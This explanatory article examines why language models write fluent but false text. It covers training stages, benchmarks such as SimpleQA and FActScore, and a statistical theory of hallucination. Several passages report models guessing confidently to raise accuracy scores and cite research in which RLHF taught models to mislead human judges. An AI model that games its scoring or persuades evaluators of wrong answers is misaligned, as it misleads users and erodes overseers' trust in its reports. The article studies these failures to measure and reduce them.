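# The Gap Between Fluency and Factual Reliability in Language Models

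## What fluency and factual reliability are, and how training shapes each

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from a very large body of human writing which pieces tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and produce clear, orderly prose on almost any subject, but the prose can be just as clear when it is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Each looks like a real dissertation in the field, but all three titles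 and years were wrong. None of the chatbots had searched the web.

Newer systems did no better on a similar question six months later. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for and got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

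### Two separate qualities

Fluency is how grammatical, coherent, well organised and natural a text is, whether or not it is true. Researchers who measure it try to exclude truth from the score. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate texts for fluency from 1 to 5 and instructed it that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." The judge's fluency rubric in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also includes an instruction to ignore factual content.

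Factual reliability is how far a reader can depend on a model's statements. A reliable model is right when it asserts something and says so when it does not know. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention, and accuracy figures don't distinguish it from a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, getting 24% right compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. When the models did answer, about three in four of o4-mini's answers were false, compared with a little over half of the newer model's. Both error rates are high, but the newer model is clearly safer to consult.

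A text can have either quality without the other. The dissertation answers are fluent and false. For the reverse case, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a test in which models turned short lists of facts into prose in several languages, including Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Large models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness to the supplied facts in Upper Sorbian but only 3.53 for fluency. That gap of 1.32 points compares with 0.54 in English. (Faithfulness here means agreement with the input, some of which was deliberately untrue.)

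Older software was often accurate but not fluent. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that when medical texts were simplified for lay readers, systems built from hand-written rules mostly preserved the facts but made grammatical errors, while the neural systems that replaced them mostly made factual errors, often in perfect prose. Yet the most fluent systems in the paper's own competition were generally also rated highly factual. Fluency and accuracy can therefore improve together, at least when the model has the source document. Accuracy is harder to achieve on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory.

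A fluent error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Many definitions require fluency. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as text that is fluent and syntactically correct but inaccurate or unsupported, and *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) uses a similar definition. Under such a definition, a model whose wrong answers become better written hallucinates more, even if it makes no more mistakes.

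### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a chatbot in stages, adjusting the model at each stage to improve some score. The model gets better at whatever the score measures, so it matters whether that includes truth.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. The model reads a huge collection of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Training lowers the average penalty. The penalty is calculated the same way for false sentences as for true ones, and OpenAI points out that no statement is labeled true or false.

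Models still learn many true statements at this stage, because widely repeated statements are often correct. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the data. Someone's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the data, so models learn them far more thoroughly than isolated facts.

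A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with another question. Post-training, meaning all the training that follows, turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, lists the same sequence for its ordinary assistant and its reasoning model: fine-tuning on examples, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers.

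In fine-tuning, people or other models supply example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. It is usually scored the same way as in pretraining, but on the words of the example answer. This rewards truth only indirectly, through the choices of whoever wrote or selected the examples. If they checked their facts, the model imitates checked facts, but it also learns to sound like a confident expert, and it can do so even on questions where it has no facts to give. The number of examples has grown. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

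Those pairs belong to preference tuning, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a number, and the difference $d$ between two answers' numbers stands for the chance that a rater would prefer the higher one, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Finally they adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. (Some newer methods learn from the preference pairs directly and skip the separate reward model.)

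RLHF scores a model's answers by predicted human approval. Truth affects the score only as far as raters notice it and care about it, and in the early projects they had limited reason to do either. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic told their raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

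One of the Anthropic team's test cases shows what a reward model can learn from such data. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer apologises for not knowing. The other is a tidy explanation, supposedly from a government website, that gives the total number of electors as 270. (The total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.) The reward model scored the tidy answer much higher. The case was unusual for the model because researchers had written both answers by hand, and it had trained only on machine-written text. It chose the better answer 86% of the time on the whole test set, but in each of its three most confident mistakes it chose a well-written, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

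RLHF did not necessarily make those models less truthful overall. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT added invented material in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3, its base model. (Ouyang and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, but it is a share of all outputs, so it is not comparable with rates that count wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly.) Bai and colleagues found that their larger models improved on every standard test they ran except TriviaQA, a trivia test. Human ratings can therefore improve truthfulness even though they reward it only indirectly. *Truthful AI* (2021) had already argued that human feedback may teach a system to be truthful if it reliably penalises falsehoods, but that raters may mark a complex false claim as true.

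The last stage replaces the rater with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it, the model attempts tasks whose outcome software can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches, whether code passes its tests, or whether an agent found the fact it was looking for. The score measures correctness directly, but often only for the part that the program checks. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) notes that such training often rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning is flawed, and Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, treat outcome-only rewards as a source of hallucination risk. Rewarding correctness also does little to improve presentation. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model rewarded only for right answers gave explanations that human judges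 generally found unconvincing.

Post-training as a whole strongly affects style. Anand and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue, and matched the results for length. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The researchers had first filtered out degenerate base-model text, which hints that base models are less dependable writers. The effect on style varies by developer. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted 10.6 em dashes per thousand words in essays by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and none in those by Meta's Llama models, though a Llama base model used a few. Freeburg credits RLHF with the difference, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning on examples. Neither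 study tested whether post-training also made the text more factually accurate.

### Which gap, and widening along what?

The phrase "gap between fluency and reliability" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The simplest gap is between writing quality and accuracy. It concerns only the text, and researchers can study it by grading the same answers separately for each.

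Another gap lies between how confident an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. It is judged by calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days for which they give an 80% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A bare date expresses no doubt, yet three incompatible dates are good evidence that the model had no basis for any of them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this pattern confabulation. A developer could narrow this gap without adding knowledge or making the writing worse, by getting the model to say "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong.

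The remaining gap is between what readers believe and what is true, so it depends on readers as well as the model. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites work in which users based their trust in AI on fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlooked accuracy when nobody corrected the errors. Shao adds that researchers still need to properly test how persuasive hallucinations are.

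These gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 answers wrong and readers catch half of the errors, leaving them with 20 false beliefs. If a better model gets only 20 wrong but writes so persuasively that readers catch none, they still end up with 20 false beliefs. The gap between writing and accuracy may well have narrowed, but each remaining error is more dangerous because readers are less likely to catch it.

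Whether the gap is widening can also depend on the comparison, which may be between the same model before and after a stage of training, between small and large models, or between old and new releases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made the larger models more truthful and the smallest one slightly less so, so model size can determine whether training helps or hurts. The comparison between old and new releases matters most to users, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a new model usually differs from the old one in size, data and training recipe all at once.

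## How the gap can be measured

Measuring the gap takes at least two scores, one for how well a text reads and one for whether it is true. The methods for each developed separately, and most tests produce only one score.

### Scoring fluency

Fluency has no answer key, so researchers rely on a judge, either a person or a language model. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two texts that answer the same prompt and decides which reads better. The judge may mistake correctness or helpfulness for fluency. Anand and colleagues therefore instructed their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, not to penalize false claims and to disregard relevance, persuasiveness, depth, length and formality.

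On the judge's five-point scale, a 3 means that problems make the reader slow down or re-read in places, a 4 allows small slips that the reader passes straight over, and a 5 means that the text reads naturally from start to finish. The higher score wins and equal scores tie. The researchers ran every pair twice with the order swapped, in case the judge favored whichever text came first. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties for one kind of text in $N$ comparisons, its win rate is

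$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{N},$$

so 0.5 means parity. Over 50 prompts, post-trained models had a fluency win rate of 0.944 against their base models and scored 1.69 points higher on average. One of the researchers also scored 60 pairs by hand without knowing which system had written what. The post-trained models came out ahead again, but by only 0.86 points, and there were more ties. A single rater from the research team is a thin check, but it supports the direction of the result more than its size.

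No text can score above 5 on a scale like this, and the judge must declare a tie when both texts are fully fluent. That works for comparing an assistant with a base model, whose text often has visible faults. But two recent assistants that both write clean prose would tie on nearly every prompt, even if one wrote much better. The ceiling also biases any measurement of the gap over time. Once fluency scores are near 5, they can hardly rise, so almost any gain in accuracy will look like a narrowing of the gap. Asking judges which text they prefer would remove the ceiling, but preference mixes style with content, which the exclusions were meant to prevent.

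### Short questions with one answer

Facts that fit in a few words are the easiest to score. SimpleQA, on which OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Paid trainers wrote questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. To make sure the questions were hard, each writer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again if none was wrong.

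A language model then compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer gets the same mark whether it is confident or hesitant, although a reader would probably treat the two differently. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is marked incorrect. Doubt therefore affects the mark only when a model declines to commit to an answer.

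AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers knowledge that people use at work. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For instance, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

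Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grader has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the answer key has 24.8. The score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and counts abstentions and partially correct answers as zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of the 36 they tested. The highest refusal rate among those models was 58%.

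A revision of the question set limits comparisons over time. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty or ambiguous ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models score 2 points lower on average than on the original version, but the median drop is only 0.6, so some models' scores must have fallen much further than most. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models. Comparing an old model's original score with a new model's version 1.1 score will usually understate progress slightly, and could understate it a lot for some models.

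### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gives $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones, and abstains $a$ times. The usual scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+w+a} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{w}{c+w+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-w}{c+w+a}$$

Accuracy and the error rate are shares of all questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it abstained. AA-Omniscience also counts partly correct answers in the denominators. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions.

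These scores can disagree about whether a new model is an improvement. Take an old model and two possible successors, each answering the same 100 questions:

| | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Abstained | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Wrong among answers given | 62.5% | 36.8% | 9.1% |
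| Hallucination rate | 71.4% | 87.5% | 10% |
| Net score | −20 | +25 | +45 |

Model A answers twice as many questions correctly as the old model and makes 15 fewer errors, so an answer picked at random is much less likely to be false. If both models write equally well, the gap between fluency and accuracy has clearly narrowed by this measure. But the hallucination rate has risen from 71% to 87.5%. When model A lacks the answer, it almost always gives a false one, in the same assured prose as its true ones. The gap has therefore widened when measured by how well a model signals that it lacks an answer.

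The rise does not even prove that model A guesses more readily. Suppose the old model learned 30 more facts, 15 of them on questions it used to get wrong and 15 on questions it used to decline. It would then have 60 right, 35 wrong and 5 abstentions, matching model A's results, without having changed its response to any question it still cannot answer. Its hallucination rate would rise only because the set of questions it cannot answer has changed. The rate is therefore a poor measure of a change in behavior when accuracy has also changed, unless researchers compare the models on questions that neither can answer. In a similar real case, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro covered more facts but remained just as inclined to answer wrongly instead of admitting uncertainty.

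Model B looks better than model A on every measure except accuracy, but whether it is more useful depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses $p$ points, model A scores $60-35p$ and model B scores $50-5p$. Model A scores higher when $p$ is below one third, as it might be in a pub quiz or a brainstorming session, and model B scores higher when $p$ is above that. AA-Omniscience sets $p$ at 1. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9, under which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and no model they tested reached that level.

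SimpleQA's usual summary number is a less strict measure, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It equals $2c/(2c+2w+a)$, where $c$, $w$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, wrong and unattempted answers. Wei and colleagues point out that this score can reward guessing. The formula implies that one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model at 40% gains from any guess with better than a one-in-five chance. A model can therefore raise its F-score by guessing more, even if it has learned nothing.

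### Longer answers

Many requests to a chatbot call for a paragraph or more, and a paragraph can be partly true. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their solution was to split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check every one against a chosen source. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in text $y$, and $C$ is the source, the text's score is

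$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A_y},$$

and the model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it does not decline.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. All three were less accurate on obscure people and on facts that came late in the text.

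The formula gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong nationality. It also doesn't penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scores well although it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model could raise its score by writing less or by declining difficult prompts, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

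In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers released LongFact, a set of prompts, along with F1@K, a score that rewards coverage as well as accuracy. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a part of LongFact that spans 38 topics and adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. An automatic checker counts the supported claims, $S$, and the unsupported ones, $N$. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision, $S/(S+N)$, and recall, $S/K$ capped at 1. $K$ is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want, which *FactAlign* sets at 100.

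The choice between these scores can reverse a result. Suppose one answer makes 50 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and a longer answer makes 100 and 50. The shorter answer scores higher on precision, the measure used in FActScore, by 83% to 67%. The longer one scores higher on F1@100, by 80% to 62.5%, even though it contains five times as many unsupported claims. If training makes answers longer and more detailed, they may therefore appear less reliable when measured by precision but better when measured by F1@100.

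Scores on short questions don't reliably predict the accuracy of longer text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both on their own and as parts of a more complex query. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy changed with a question's position in the query, and correct answers and errors each tended to occur in runs.

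*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, averages scores on four tests: closed-book questions, questions that call for a web search, questions about images, and long answers that must stick to a supplied document. The average can hide large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, 52.0 and 50.4, but o3 got 57% on the closed-book questions and 36% on the supplied documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% and 70%. On these scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like the better choice for summarizing contracts, and o3 for settling arguments about history. A trend in one kind of accuracy also may not appear in another.

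### Why the two scores cannot simply be subtracted

Fluency is measured as a rating on a scale that somebody devised or as a win rate against other text, while accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Subtracting one from the other requires converting them to a common scale, and the choice of conversion can determine whether the gap seems to narrow or widen. Suppose fluency rises from 3 to 4 on the five-point scale while accuracy rises from 40% to 62%. If fluency is expressed as a share of the maximum score, it goes from 60% to 80%, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 18. But the scale starts at 1, so it is just as reasonable to treat 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%. Fluency then goes from 50% to 75%, and the gap for the same texts widens from 10 points to 13.

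Few tests score both fluency and factual reliability. Min and colleagues, for example, do not evaluate fluency or coherence. Researchers can still report that one quality rose while the other did not, but they cannot say which rose faster without choosing a way to convert between the two scales.

One way to measure the gap is to compare approval with correctness on the same answers, so that both are shares of the same total. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and judges who don't have the answer key accept 45 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Approval is 65%, which is 15 points above correctness. If further training makes the answers more convincing but no more correct, judges might accept 45 of the 50 right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Approval would then be 75%, and the gap would grow to 25 points.

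In the excess, right answers that judges reject partly cancel out wrong answers that they accept. The human false positive rate measures only the second kind of mistake. It is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as right, and in the example it rises from 40% to 60%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* uses this measure. It needs to be read alongside the share of right answers that judges accept, because judges who became more lenient about everything would also accept more wrong answers. In the example that share is 90% both times, so general leniency does not explain the rise.

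Multiplying the human false positive rate by the error rate gives the number of false beliefs per question. If readers accepted 60% of the old model's 50 errors, they would have to accept 86% of model A's 35 for it to do as much damage. An experiment could test whether they do, but only on tasks where somebody can establish the right answer independently of the judges. (Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy also avoids the problem of units, since both are percentages.)

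### Errors in the tests

Every measure of accuracy depends on an answer key, and the keys contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were faulty. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years, so a question asking for the year has two correct answers. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in the key to TruthfulQA and report that its questions have entered training data. They also distinguish factual errors from hallucinations in a stricter sense. A model whose training ended in 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but it isn't a hallucination in the stricter sense because it agrees with the model's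 training data.

A benchmark's 3% error rate matters little when models score 40% but a great deal when they approach 100%, and it can also matter when two models have similar scores. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions and tracked how the changes affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score. Removing or correcting questions with conflicting sources raised the score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it to 58.4%. Dropping 73 questions that had become too easy then lowered it to 55.6%.

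Automatic graders also make errors. The original SimpleQA grader marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as incorrect because the answer key listed 2,111,578. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades, so such errors may be rare on short questions. Longer answers are harder to grade. In the image test of the FACTS Leaderboard, only 63% of the contradictions the grader flagged were real according to human annotators, and the grader missed 22% of the contradictions the annotators found.

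A grader without a source to consult can greatly overestimate accuracy. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check biographies from memory, it accepted 90% of the claims in the ones it had written, though people had found only 58% of those claims supported. Retrieving Wikipedia passages reduced the error to about 7 points, and the best combination of methods came within 1 point. Even that method is less reliable on any single claim than on the average, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

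The questions are also unrepresentative, usually on purpose. SimpleQA favors questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard includes only questions that five openly available models all failed. A score of 40% on such a test doesn't mean a model is wrong about most of what people ask. The topics can also be lopsided. Haas and colleagues counted 119 SimpleQA questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and a third of the benchmark's answers are dates. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries.

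Selecting questions by difficulty also distorts trends. If questions are chosen partly because a model failed them, that model starts with an artificially low score, and its successors seem to improve more than they would on randomly chosen questions. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which had played no part in the selection. Those models also scored poorly, which suggests that the questions are difficult in general, but this check does not measure how much of the successors' improvement comes from the selection.

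## What theory predicts about fluent errors

Large language models rarely make spelling mistakes, but they often invent dates and names. According to the most developed explanation, which is mathematical, pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and the usual way of grading models then rewards them for guessing.

### Patterns and arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues use photos of pets to show why some things are learnable and others aren't. Given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to label new ones. No algorithm could learn to label new photos with the pets' birthdays, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Spelling is learnable in the way that telling cats from dogs is, and spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. No rule predicts a person's birthday either, so a model can know it only if it has seen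 it.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. That 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can work it out even if nobody has written it down. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a program that used the same skill to write whole sentences about people's lunches would describe meals that nobody ate. Predicting text well and writing truthfully are therefore different goals, although the same model is used for both.

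Other errors arise because the model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models of this kind process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can remove this kind of error, but not errors about facts missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

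### Why writing is at least as hard as checking

To turn this intuition into a bound, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task. Take a collection of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and ask of each one, "Is it valid?" Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are false statements picked at random. A language model can serve as the classifier: it counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They prove that

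$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid?" questions that the model gets wrong when used as a classifier.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so their ratio is small.
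- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof deals separately with statements above and below the cutoff. The model generates each false statement above the cutoff with probability greater than $1/|E|$, but each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as they appear as mistakes in the test.

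The classifier's other mistakes are true statements below the cutoff. Suppose they make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements below the cutoff and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of the 30% must be false, which is again twice the classifier's error.

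A single unknown birthday illustrates the bound. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information about the birthday gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No statement lies above the cutoff, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

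Now suppose the model always outputs "I don't know", which counts as valid, while the training text always gives the date. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The model makes no errors, but it predicts the text very poorly.

Pretraining pushes models away from this escape. If statements above the cutoff make up 80% of real text but the model gives them 90% of its probability, moving some of that probability elsewhere will lower the training loss. Training therefore tends to make $\delta$ small. OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text would not solve the problem either, because a calibrated model reproduces the rate of such replies in the text, which need not match the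 gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the share of questions about things the model has never seen. Kalai and Vempala estimated that share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. 200 are of people who appear only once, and the other 800 are of 100 better-known people. If the mentions are shuffled, there is a 20% chance that the last one is of somebody who appears nowhere else. The chance that the next mention would be of somebody new is about the same.

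About 20% of the questions a calibrated base model gets will therefore be about unfamiliar people, if the questions resemble its training data. The text usually gives a date in such cases, so the model does too, and that date is almost always wrong. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

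The 20% is a share of all mentions, not of all people. In the example, two-thirds of the people appear only once, but the predicted error rate is still 20%. The predicted errors are about people who never appear, not those who appear once, whose birthdays a model could memorize. The once-seen facts are used only to estimate how common the unseen people are.

The original theorem covered only text generated without a question, and it left out abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both. If $N$ is the number of training examples, $\text{sr}$ the share of them that are once-seen facts, and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then with at least 99% probability

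$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The corrections matter for small datasets. With 1,000 examples, the third term is greater than 2, so the bound rules out no error rate. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, so the minimum error rate in the 20% case is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate in this case is at most about 20%, so the minimum could not be much higher.

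The rule fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong, but it does not explain why they invent books and articles. Kalai and Vempala point out that publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references, so their argument gives no statistical reason for models to invent them. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. The false dissertation titles that chatbots attributed to Adam Kalai may well have a similar cause.

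Experiments on small models support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used 10,000 film facts to train simple models that predict each word from the one before it, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is about half the increase that perfect calibration would imply, and miscalibration also rose with the share of once-seen facts. The bound allows this, but it means that the share of once-seen facts does not precisely predict a model's error rate.

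Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models. They fine-tuned T5-small, an early Google model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times near the end of training. The model's false statements fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. But the same late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, while repeating examples early in training reduced them by 8–10%. They also warn that a model may keep returning to the repeated facts, in which case it would be more reliable partly because it covers fewer topics.

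### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

These bounds apply to base models, and developers could in principle train a chatbot to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, guessing never lowers a model's score. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

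Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention still scores zero. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect to score

$$c - L(1-c),$$

which is above zero only when $c > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$, which rearranges to

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

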